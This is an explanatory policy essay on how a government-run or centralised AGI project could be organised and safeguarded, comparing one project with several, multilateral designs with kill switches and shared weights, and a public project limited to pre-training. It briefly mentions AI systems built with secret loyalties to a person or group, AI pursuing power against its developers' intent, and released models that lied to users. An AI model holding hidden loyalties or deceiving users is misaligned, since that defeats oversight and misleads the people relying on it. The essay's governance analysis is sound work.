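# Institutional design and safeguards for a government-run AI project

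## What a government-run AI project is and the forms it could take

A government-run AI project is a programme in which a state builds AI models itself or directs the people who build them. Most such programmes are modest and operate alongside a private industry. The far-reaching version is a centralised project, in which one government-controlled programme does all of a country's or an alliance's frontier AI development. Frontier models are those among the most capable at the time. People who propose or predict a centralised project are usually thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work.

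AI companies now restrain one another to some degree, because a customer, employee or government department that dislikes one company can go to another. A centralised project would have no domestic rival, so it would have to be restrained by policy, such as its charter, budget and board, and the laws on what it may do. The dispute over centralising is largely about whether such rules can restrain a single project as well as competition restrains several companies. The answer depends much on which parts of the work the state takes over and what kind of organisation it sets up.

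### How companies make and sell a frontier model

*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), a study from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, divides the AI supply chain into four layers. From the bottom up, they are hardware (chips and the machines that make them), cloud computing (data centres and networks), models and their data, and applications such as ChatGPT.

Work on a model starts with pre-training, which is usually the largest stage and gives the model its general abilities. The developer feeds a neural network a vast amount of text and other data, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called model weights, after each error. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Because the weights are a file, a thief who copies them gets the full model without paying to train it.

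The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further to behave in particular ways, such as following instructions, writing software or refusing certain requests. A company that wants a model for one narrow job can fine-tune an existing one for a tiny fraction of what pre-training cost. Alongside this work, staff and sometimes outside evaluators test the model's safety, checking whether it can help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and whether it stays within its instructions. Finally, the company sells access. Customers with API access send requests over a network to the company's servers, which hold the weights and run the model. Some developers publish the weights instead, and cannot withdraw them afterwards.

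In the United States, private companies control nearly all of this. Chip designers and cloud providers own much of the hardware, while AI developers own the weights, employ the researchers and decide when to train and release models. Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said in early 2026 that government contracts would not oblige the company to give the Defense Department access to an AGI. "We control which models we deploy," she added, as SoylentNews reported. Late that year, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. Nobody outside the company had the authority to order either delay.

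A government could step in at any of these points. If it takes over only the testing, it becomes a regulator with a veto. If it takes over pre-training and keeps the weights, it decides what every later product can be built from, even when private firms do the fine-tuning and selling. Controlling the data centres is cruder, but it gives the state a say in who can train models at all.

### Six organisational forms

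"The government" is an imprecise name for the owner of such a project. The table shows the usual arrangements for six forms the project could take, based on American practice. A founding statute could set different arrangements.

| Form | Who owns the weights | Who employs the staff | Who pays | Who can dismiss the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | The government | The government | Congress, by appropriation | The President, within any limits in the statute |
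| Government corporation | The corporation, which the state owns | The corporation, often on its own pay scales | Its own revenue, loans or appropriations | The board or the President, as the charter provides |
| Government-owned laboratory run by a contractor | The government | The contractor | Congress, through the contract | The contractor, with the sponsoring department able to press for it |
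| Nationalised companies | The companies, now state property | The companies | Their revenue and the treasury | The state as shareholder, through the board |
| Public-private partnership | Whichever partner the contract names | Mostly the companies | Both sides | Each partner for its own staff; a joint board for the venture |
| Public option | The public body that builds the model | That body, or universities working for it | A public budget, perhaps with user fees | The parent ministry, agency or university |

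The last column deserves more attention than it usually gets. A President who can dismiss an agency head overnight can use that power against someone reckless or against someone who refuses an improper order. A government corporation is a publicly owned body with its own charter, budget and commercial powers. It can slow such dismissals if its board members serve legally protected fixed terms. In a contractor-run laboratory, such as Los Alamos, where the United States designs nuclear weapons, the scientists work for an employer other than the state, which gives them a little distance from politics. But the people with direct access to the model weights then answer first to a contractor, regardless of who legally owns the weights.

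Ownership and centralisation are also separate matters. A government could nationalise three AI companies and let them keep competing, or merge them into one programme while leaving the shares in private hands. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, from "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes or profit-sharing, and rejects both. The distinction is useful even to readers who disagree with his verdict, because a state that holds half the shares in several companies gains influence over all of them without creating a centralised project. A public option does not create one either, because the private firms keep operating.

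### The calls of 2024

The best-known statement of the idea is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. The chapter is mainly a forecast that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his account, AI grows more capable and more lucrative until a frightening event changes officials' minds. This could be a demonstration, perhaps of a model that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery that China has infiltrated the leading laboratories. The laboratories then merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

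He does not expect the researchers to go onto the military payroll, although he does not exclude it. He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggests a joint venture between cloud providers, AI laboratories and the government. This is the public-private partnership in the table, tied so closely to the national security agencies that private ownership would matter little. He defers the details, which is a large omission because they include who could dismiss the project's head and who could stop the head from misusing the project.

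The idea of a government-run AI project moved from essay to official advice on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The top recommendation of 32, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The wartime comparison has remained in use, but Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

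As of early December 2026, no country is known to run a centralised AI project. The American laboratories remain private. They have signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and Ya Libnan found no new laws eleven weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first called for outside oversight that September. Washington has started a science programme, the Genesis Mission, and has threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel firms to accept government contracts, but neither step centralised frontier development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that building AGI might be better as a government project but that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory," according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. The Chinese state holds stakes in many AI firms and has influence over the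 leading ones, but this does not amount to a single programme. A secret project could escape notice. There is also still time for Aschenbrenner's forecast to come true. He predicted that the government would move late and then all at once, as it did with the atomic bomb, so its slowness so far is only weak evidence against him.

### Reasons for centralising, and the main fear

Aschenbrenner relies most on the need to secure the model weights. He argues that a private company probably cannot withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence, and that real protection would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of staff, work inside secure government facilities, and physical defence of the data centres. He thinks security alone is nearly enough to justify a single government project. It is a good reason for the state to help guard the weights, but a state could in principle guard the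 weights of three companies. To justify a single project, one must also show that guarding several sites is much harder or that companies would never accept the restrictions.

Competition between companies is another reason to centralise. Companies that race one another have an incentive to cut testing short, and a company that pauses alone loses ground. A single project with a lead could use some of that lead to work on safety without first persuading its rivals. But the race between countries would remain, and centralising might speed it up. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimated that a unified national project could carry out a training run of 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> computing operations by the end of 2027, a scale that an earlier Epoch study had considered for the end of the decade. The annual cost, as a share of American output, would be below that of NASA during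 the Apollo programme. With no project under way in December 2026, that date looks out of reach. But the paper also estimated that pooling existing computing resources under one organisation would by itself bring progress forward by about a year. That estimate does not depend on when the project starts, and it implies that even a project founded to slow development would be able to accelerate it.

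Aschenbrenner also argues for a government project on the grounds of public control. He finds it absurd that a chief executive or a nonprofit board might command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. Societies check governments that hold such weapons through constitutions, courts, legislatures and officers who refuse illegal orders, he observes, and nobody proposes to check them by giving private companies arsenals of their own. This is probably his best argument, but it depends on the old checks still working once AI does the work of officials. An officer's refusal can stop an illegal order because the order needs an officer to carry it out. If AI systems can do the job of the officer and the staff below, refusing no longer stops the order, unless someone has built the systems to refuse such orders too.

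The main fear about a centralised project starts from here. Power concentration means that a small group gains far more control over AI, and through it over society, than anyone can check. The group might be the project's leadership, the President's circle, or a few engineers with access to the weights. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list "authoritarian power grabs" among the failures that a US national project would have to avoid. They also rate several scenarios by risk:

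| Scenario in Barnett and Scher | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development, light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" covers harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship. On these ratings, centralising greatly reduces the risk of misuse, because fewer people can access the models, but raises the risks of war and lasting tyranny. The risk that AI escapes human control stays the same. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, by two researchers who favour an international halt over either scenario. They still help explain why someone could accept the whole security argument and oppose the project. Whether several projects would be safer than one is a separate, contested question.

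### Public AI and the public option

Many governments are already building AI resources on a smaller scale, under the name of public AI. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, define public AI as publicly accessible models that public bodies fund, provide and govern. They describe three institutions that could do this: a service that competes with private ones, a national agency modelled on a national health service, or a set of library-like organisations that help people use a variety of models. Others define the term differently. Sitaraman and Parek include chips and data centres but not regulation, whereas Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, in *Policy 101*, a primer from Harvard's Ash Center, include utility-style regulation of private companies.

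Sitaraman and Parek studied nine governments and found four approaches. A single country may use different approaches at different layers of the supply chain.

- **Outsourced provision.** The government contracts with private firms. India's national programme obtained access to more than 18,000 graphics chips from ten bidders, who keep ownership and offer discounted rates for an initial 36 months. This is the fastest route. It also leaves the state dependent on its suppliers and less able to judge what it is buying.
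- **Networked collaboration.** The state funds universities and research institutes, as New York does with its Empire AI computing centre. Existing networks make this fairly easy to start, but they would need enormous scale to match private industry.
- **State-corporate fusion.** The state works through investment funds and firms it owns or influences, as in China and the United Arab Emirates. Leaders get direct influence over development, and outsiders find it hard to tell public benefit from private gain.
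- **Public options.** The government builds and runs AI resources that coexist with private ones. Japan's ABCI computing system, open to both public researchers and companies, is one case. The approach adds competition and keeps expertise inside the state, at the price of heavy and sustained public spending.

None of the four is a centralised project. Fusion comes closest because it already puts political and commercial power in the same hands.

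The public option became openly disputed in the United States in early summer 2026. New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026) summarizes Ezra Klein's argument in the *New York Times* on 31 May that AI's public benefits need deliberate investment in data, financing and computing power. At about the same time, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that a public fund take half the stock of the large AI companies, with voting shares and seats on their boards.

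Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's worry about the power of a few owners but prefer a public option to his proposed fund. (The co-author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) They argue that a government that owns shares profits when the shares rise, which gives it a reason to relax regulation and promote sales. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, holds large stakes in oil companies but, in their view, has not pushed them towards climate action. A public model would instead set a baseline that private products had to meet or beat. Their example is Apertus, a language model that researchers at Swiss universities built on public supercomputers with appropriately licensed data. They concede that it does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance.

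For critics, that concession is nearly the whole case. Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, predicts in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. He cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the price of scarce engineers and chips, and the likelihood that legislators would fight over where to put the data centres. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, had already called hiring the biggest obstacle and denied that a bigger salary budget would overcome it. Vincent and colleagues agree that a public model risks irrelevance if it isn't competitive, but add that building even a weak one would teach officials things about the technology that they can't learn from writing regulations. Apertus may already be worth its cost for that experience,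 though it can hardly put much pressure on the leading companies while it is so far behind them.

These objections do not all apply equally to a centralised project. Cost and hiring are serious problems for a public option, because it has to compete with private firms for the same engineers and chips. A centralised project might instead absorb the firms, including their staff and data centres. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for something close to this, to take AI away from "oligarchs". Some researchers would leave, but they would have no other frontier laboratory in the country to join.

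Political bias would be harder to detect under a centralised project than under a public option. Nighohossian warns that whoever holds office could decide which sources a government model relies on and which values it reflects. A citizen who suspects this under a public option can pay for a private model and compare the answers. A centralised project would remove that check, because every frontier model made in the country would come from the same programme.

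## One project or several: the argument that safeguards are weaker than competition

A citizen who can compare two companies' models has a small check on both. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines what else would change if several developers became one. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies could handle the arrival of very capable AI, published the note. Hadshar and Davidson define centralising as either merging all existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. In the version they posted on the LessWrong forum, they explain that "Western" means roughly "American", because they expect no plausible AGI developer outside the United States and China.

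Davidson adds in the forum discussion that AI development is centralised only if a single project does all the pre-training. By this definition, a government that made three companies seek a licence for every large training run would not have centralised development, however strict the licensing. The fair comparison is therefore between one project and several regulated ones, rather than between one project and today's lightly regulated companies.

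### What would change with one project

Hadshar and Davidson expect centralisation to reduce racing between Western companies less than its supporters hope. Teams within one project can still race one another, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Rivalry also leads companies to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products where customers want them and can tell the difference. It is unclear whether these benefits outweigh the corner-cutting that rivalry encourages.

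Merging the American projects could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. Pooling chips might lengthen it, and a country with a long lead has time to pause while AI passes from human-level to superhuman ability, the stage at which Hadshar and Davidson think extra time is most valuable. But China might centralise in response, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. The merged project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had founded it to beat China, they would find it hard to stop for safety's sake even if they had time to do so.

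A single project would probably make the weights harder to steal, because there would be fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection. But the weights would also be more valuable, and China might start trying to steal them earlier, before the defences were ready. A larger project would also give a foreign intelligence service more people to recruit. In an example from the forum, three laboratories with 100 employees each become one project with 1,000. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising would more likely keep the weights from minor thieves than from China, which has the skill and motive to persist.

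They are more confident about power concentration, at least that a single project would increase it. A single project would hold more resources than any one company does now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and incentive to expose its malpractice. It would also lack the commercial reason to sell its best models widely and cheaply, so the rest of society would fall further behind it. Because government attention is limited, one project would probably grow closer to the White House than any one of five projects would.

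These conditions make a coup easier. The project's leaders could keep the most advanced systems for themselves. They could also more easily build in secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. Fewer independent experts would be in a position to find them. Hadshar and Davidson note that competition can also increase this risk, because a chief executive in a fierce race has a ready excuse for skipping the checks that would catch secret loyalties.

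They find the overall effect of centralising very unclear, but their best guess is that it is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. They say this guess could be wrong if the government cannot secure more than one project, if regulation fails to calm the race between companies, or if China lacks the chips to respond. It also depends on how they weigh the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%, and they accept that a much higher figure could reverse their conclusion. They think the difference between good and bad versions of a single project matters more than the difference between one project and several, which is a reason to consider its design carefully.

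### Policy against survival

Hadshar and Davidson describe safeguards that a single project could have:

- Many companies could fine-tune its models and compete to sell API access.
- Rules could limit how closely the project works with the rest of the government.
- The project could have to give outsiders broad information about its AI capabilities and risk analyses.
- The law could restrict its rights to earn money, pay for advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians.

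They doubt that any of these would hold as well as competition does, because each would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival" and so easier to go back on. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. A company with rivals pays a price for hoarding its best models or abusing its users, because customers and staff can leave, and enough departures would ruin it.
2. A single project has no domestic rivals, so it pays no such price.
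3. Whatever reliably restrains a single project must therefore be a rule that somebody adopted.
4. The people who adopted a rule, or their successors, can drop it. Nobody can decide that a company will survive without customers.
5. So the safeguards on a single project are easier to reverse than the restraint that competition imposes on several.

Premise 2 holds even though an American project would still compete with China. That competition would reward speed and capability, but it would do little for Americans whom the project had treated unfairly, since they could not realistically switch to a Chinese alternative.

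Premise 1 is weaker, because customers punish companies only for faults they notice and care about. One participant in the forum discussion observed in 2025 that several companies had released models that plainly lied to users, and many customers, himself included, had switched to them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this was some evidence against relying on consumer pressure, but doubted that a typical government project would do better.

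Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument, because competition also depends on decisions that people can reverse, and some rules are very hard to drop.

### Competition rests on policy too

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on rebalancing power in the age of AI, notes that New Deal officials used antitrust law to restrain concentrated private power as well as to make markets efficient. On that view, a competitive market depends partly on the state. An administration that wanted fewer AI developers could approve a merger between two of them, award all its contracts to one company, or use export licences to cut a company off from foreign customers. It could also monopolise the necessary computing resources, which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes could amount to a ban on frontier training anywhere else.

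Hadshar and Davidson partly concede the point. They cite antitrust law as one reason to think a single project is not inevitable, and acknowledge that good versions of both arrangements depend on the US government doing its job well. So premise 4 cannot mark a difference in kind between rules and competition.

Competition is still harder to remove than an internal safeguard. To end it, a government must publicly move against several rich companies that can sue, lobby and complain to millions of customers. To loosen an internal rule on who may use the best model, the head of a single project might only have to tell the staff. Competition also doesn't need an inspector, because companies watch their rivals every day to protect their income, whereas an internal rule works only if someone is still willing to enforce it.

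But competition can end without anyone deciding to end it, while a safeguard set by statute stays in force even if a competitor goes bankrupt. Rising training costs might drive out all but one company, although Hadshar and Davidson calculate that the market can support two as long as total revenue is more than double the cost of training. One company might also use AI to speed up its own research and leave the others far behind.

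In case one project pulls far ahead, they suggest outside oversight and requiring the leader to sell cheap API access to models nearly as good as its best. They would also require it to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. (Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms.) Somebody would have to adopt these rules and keep them in place. A world with several projects would therefore depend on policy at its most dangerous moment, when competition had stopped working.

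### How many people must agree before a rule goes

Some rules can also outlast the people who made them. The table ranks six American instruments from easiest to hardest to undo, based on whose consent is needed. An appropriations rider is a condition that Congress attaches to a spending act, such as a ban on using the money for a certain purpose.

| Instrument | Whose consent undoes it | Weak point |
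|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | The project's head, or its board | The change can be immediate and secret |
| Executive order | The President | A signature is enough |
| Contract | Both sides, to change its terms | The government can usually terminate and pay compensation |
| Appropriations rider | House, Senate and President, while it is in force | It lapses unless Congress renews it |
| Statute | House, Senate and President, or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto | The executive may not enforce it |
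| Treaty | The other parties, to change its terms | One party can usually withdraw after giving notice |

The safeguards that Hadshar and Davidson list could belong in any of these rows, and their argument is much stronger against safeguards in some rows than in others. If the project's director merely promises to publish risk analyses, the promise may last only as long as the director stays. If Congress bans lobbying in the project's founding statute, 41 senators can usually keep a repeal from reaching a vote. A contractual right for private companies to fine-tune the models would fall in between. The companies could sue if the government cancelled the contract, but they would be more likely to get money than the models. A rider looks as strong as a statute until the end of the budget year, when its defenders have to win a vote to keep it.

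The table puts the treaty at the bottom, as the hardest to undo, but that ranking is doubtful. Changing a treaty's terms requires the consent of other countries, but a government may be able to withdraw without even its own legislature's approval. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice and without a vote in Congress. Leaving a treaty this way is easier than repealing a statute, so a careful drafter would put the important limits in both.

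The ranking also measures only the difficulty of lawful repeal. It doesn't address Hadshar and Davidson's question of what would stop a very powerful project from simply ignoring its checks and balances. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a statute that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. Three days later President Trump issued an order telling the Justice Department not to enforce the statute for 75 days, although repealing it would have required both chambers of Congress and his signature.

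For disobedience to hurt the project, somebody outside it has to control something it needs, such as money, chips, electricity or part of the weights. The project would then put its own operation at risk by breaking its rules, as a company does when it drives its customers away. This would deliberately recreate some of the pressure that premise 1 attributes to competition. The best-developed proposals for a single project bring in other countries for this purpose.

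### MacAskill's multilateral project

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill starts from the extreme possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. The project decides which goals and rules its systems follow. If those systems then improved very quickly to far beyond human ability, the people in charge could overpower every other state.

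Like Aschenbrenner, MacAskill prefers government control to company control. He adds that a chief executive with AGI might outwit the company's board or ignore it. He also expects that a government would seize a private project once it understood the stakes, and would then have to improvise controls in a hurry.

He claims only that the scenario makes a government-led project more desirable than it would otherwise be, not that such a project is best overall. Part of his reasoning also supports the case against a national project. He considers a private company the least likely developer to become a world government, because its own state has far more force and can step in. A government's own project faces no stronger domestic power that could step in.

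MacAskill therefore looks to other countries to act as a check. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States and eight other founding members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

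Physical controls would back up the voting rules, which cannot deal with disobedience on their own. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. MacAskill includes these measures in case the United States tries to take full control after the project builds AGI.

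Much still depends on the drafting. The plan puts 23% of the shares on sale in stages. If unsold shares carried no votes, the United States would begin with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could reach the two-thirds majority by itself. Only the separate requirement of six founders would restrain it, and MacAskill omits that requirement from the draft treaty at the end of his note. Dividing the weights also offers limited protection, because computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it. Once the founders had approved daily use, a usable copy would exist in at least one data centre, quite possibly an American one.

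MacAskill tentatively prefers this plan to both a purely American project and regulated private companies, though concentration of power is one of his reasons for hesitating over the comparison with private companies. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, he and Hadshar argue that Intelsat proves a multilateral project of strategic importance can work, and that the United States can gain more from one than from acting alone. This is consistent with Hadshar's doubts about centralising, since she and Davidson had called for better designs for a single project. Forethought's introduction to this work, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), presents the plan as safer than a US-only project and adds that Forethought does not intend to pursue most of the research further.

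### An allied partnership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership of the American government, its democratic allies and the leading companies. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, suggests starting with a pilot and folding in the remaining frontier projects only if it goes well. The partnership would become a centralised project at that late stage. He ranks three ways to build advanced AI, with 1 as the best:

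| Property | Private companies | US national project | US-led allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Resistant to misuse by its owners | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are Belfield's own judgements, which he offers as a contribution to an open debate. They are still significant because he favours a joint project, yet ranks a national one last for resistance to misuse, behind private companies. He fears that officials could use a national project to undermine democracy, which is close to Hadshar and Davidson's reason for opposing one.

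Allies would have a weaker position in his plan than in MacAskill's, because he expects Washington to inform and consult them and then decide for itself. Their power would come from the threat to leave and withhold supplies. The Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines, and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. That threat would be strongest while the project still needed new hardware. It would weaken as the project grew more powerful, because an ally's departure would hurt much less once the project had trained a model that could do most of its researchers' work.

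### Does each extra project add danger?

The most developed objection on the forum compares building AGI to drawing balls from an urn that contains safe and dangerous systems. The commenter who raised it believes that destruction is easier than defence, so one dangerous system could do harm that earlier safe ones could not prevent. If so, the world should draw as few balls as possible. If each draw carried an independent 5% risk, the combined risk would be about 14% for three draws and 26% for six. Racing would add to the risk by encouraging carelessness, but the risk would grow with each draw even if no one raced.

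The calculation works less well if the projects' risks are not independent. Companies that use similar training methods will tend to fail or succeed together, so an extra project adds less danger than the calculation implies. A single project would also take the risk many times, since it would train one model after another. Its advantage is that one authority could inspect each model and stop training new ones, which is valuable only if the people in charge would in fact stop.

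One of the authors replied that more projects also mean more attempts to make AI safe, and that a dangerous system would be worse alone than among powerful systems that work as intended. Davidson went further and argued that one good project could rescue the rest by sharing a method for making AI safe, or by producing hard evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power. He would prefer five projects, two of which had solved the problem, to one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The commenter thought a shared solution would probably reduce the danger, but doubted that companies would give such valuable knowledge to competitors. Davidson conceded that a single project could become the better choice once AI can design weapons that could end the world.

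The same commenter applied the reasoning to theft. Suppose a spy has a 50% chance of breaking into one central project. With three separate companies, the spy must divide the effort, so suppose the chance falls to 33% at each. The chance of at least one success is about 70%. For three companies to be as safe as one project, the chance of a break-in at each would have to fall to about 21%. The commenter admitted that the numbers were invented, and the comparison depends on the assumption that the theft of any one company's model is as bad as the theft of the central project's.

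In reply to a similar objection, one of the authors said that what matters is whether each project is secure enough, and that several could be at once. The author expected that the government could bring two to five projects up to the fourth, and perhaps the fifth, of the five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. Belfield regards those two levels as necessary to defend against a determined state, and he reported in 2024 that no company had yet reached the third. The reply is sound in principle, but the government would have to make several projects more secure than any company had yet managed to be.

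Other objections concerned competence. Progress in AI depends on thousands of small choices about whom to hire, which ideas to pursue and how to fix a failing training run, and a single project would probably choose less well than the best of several competitors. One participant expected the Trump administration to appoint someone who neither understood the dangers nor cared about them. Another thought that centralising would slow AI down greatly and welcomed this, citing fusion research, where decades of funding had gone to one type of reactor and progress had been slow. Someone else answered that fusion had been waiting for better magnets and electronics. The authors agreed that a merged project might well be slower, but they did not want delay caused by bureaucracy, because the same incompetence would undermine the safety work. With several projects, outsiders can at least compare them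 and tell which one is badly run.

In a later reply on the forum, an author, apparently Davidson, wrote that he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. Keeping the number at two would also require a rule. Some authority would have to decide who may train a frontier model and reject any third applicant, and both licence holders would have a strong incentive to lobby to keep the limit.

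## A public project that only pre-trains, with companies fine-tuning and selling access

Davidson has also sketched a way to keep a single project while still having companies compete. A Pre-Training Project would build each new model and test it for catastrophic dangers, and the law would bar it from doing anything else. More than five private companies would turn the model into products and sell them. Hadshar and Davidson mention a version of this design in their Forethought note, as one of the ideas they would like to see developed. The sketch leaves open choices that would determine how independent the companies would be of their only supplier.

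### How the work would be divided

The project would pre-train each new model and then assess whether it posed a global catastrophic risk, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that has only been pre-trained does not reliably follow instructions, so testers would miss much of what it can do. Davidson therefore allows the project to do some post-training, which means any training after pre-training, including fine-tuning. The project could post-train a model to test it, and could study whether particular post-training methods are safe. It could also build AI agents, which are models set up to carry out long tasks by themselves, for AI research and development work such as writing code and running experiments.

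The companies would take over once the model had passed the project's tests. They would fine-tune it for their customers and write the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task. They would also design products, sell API access and test each product for its intended use. For example, after the project had tested whether the model could help someone start an epidemic, a company selling a medical assistant would test whether it recommends the wrong dose.

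Davidson expects this design to remove much of the power a single project would otherwise have. The project could not steer the technology's uses for its own benefit or charge the public monopoly prices, and it would have no huge profits to spend on lobbying. He also expects less racing within the West, because only the project could increase the effective compute used in pre-training. He concedes that it is still unclear whether rules could robustly limit the project's power.

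The companies would have a financial reason to defend the ban on selling, because they would lose business if the project broke it. But they would also depend on the project for the next model, so a company might overlook a breach rather than risk receiving that model late.

Pre-training is also a less natural boundary between the project's work and the companies' than it might seem. Developers now get large gains from reinforcement learning after pre-training, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. If companies could do this at any scale, some frontier development would move to them and they might race one another again. A statute could cap the computation a company may add to a model, but regulators would have to keep revising the cap because better methods can achieve more with the same computation.

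### Weights or API access

Davidson does not specify whether the companies would receive the model weights. A company with the weights could run the model in its own data centres and keep serving customers even if the project turned against it. Its engineers could also search the model for secret loyalties with methods that require access to the model's internal numbers. That would restore some of the independent expertise that Hadshar and Davidson fear a merger would destroy.

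This arrangement weakens security because each company's copy of the model would give thieves another target, much as several separate projects would. A company could also fine-tune away the refusals the project had built in, perhaps without anyone outside the company noticing.

The alternative is to keep the weights on the project's servers. Companies would send in their training data, and the project would run the resulting versions for them. It could then cut off a dangerous user at once. But it would also operate every frontier AI product in the country, which is far more than pre-training. The project could read the companies' data, learn who their customers were and slow down the service of a company it disliked.

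Independent hosts might avoid the worst problems of both options. A cloud provider would hold the weights in guarded data centres, and licensed companies would fine-tune and run the model there without being able to copy it. Part of this arrangement already exists. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Amazon's cloud service offered a powerful Anthropic model from one American region to a list of approved organisations. The Pre-Training Project's host would have to be independent of both the project and the companies, or it could abuse the same information.

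### Who screens dangerous fine-tuning

In Davidson's division of labour, the project studies the safety of post-training methods, and the companies assess particular uses. If a company applied an approved method to dangerous data, both checks could miss it. The project's original tests might reveal little about the resulting product, because one pre-trained model can become products with very different risks.

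On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, and Claude Mythos 5.2. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. To use it, customers must pass one of Anthropic's verification programmes or use a security product for its business customers. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find and exploit software flaws. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rated the model's cyber abilities "Critical", the company's highest risk level, and that it accepts requests only from approved networks by default. Under Davidson's plan, a private company could do this kind of training, so somebody would have to decide whether to allow it and who may use the resulting model.

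A separate regulator would be better suited to screening fine-tuned versions than either the companies or the project. A company has an obvious motive to approve its own product. The project has more expertise, but screening would give it a reason to inspect every company's plans and a way to obstruct those it disliked. A regulator could test each version in a few dangerous fields before sale and leave ordinary quality to the companies. This would be easiest if independent hosts ran the models, because the regulator could see every version on their machines. If the companies held the weights, the regulator would have to trust them to submit every version.

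The regulator might also find that no known safeguard is good enough. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it could not yet release a model with Mythos Preview's hacking skills to everyone. As far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to allow legitimate security work.

### Which companies qualify, and when they get each model

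Someone would also have to choose the companies. American officials took on a similar task in June 2026, when OpenAI restricted its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Altman told his staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information (summarised in McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI called the restriction temporary and did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

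Deciding each case separately lets officials respond quickly to a threat, but it also lets them reward their friends. Even if every decision is honest, a rejected company cannot tell that it was treated fairly. If the same officials decided who could sell the only frontier model in the country, they could make or ruin almost any AI company.

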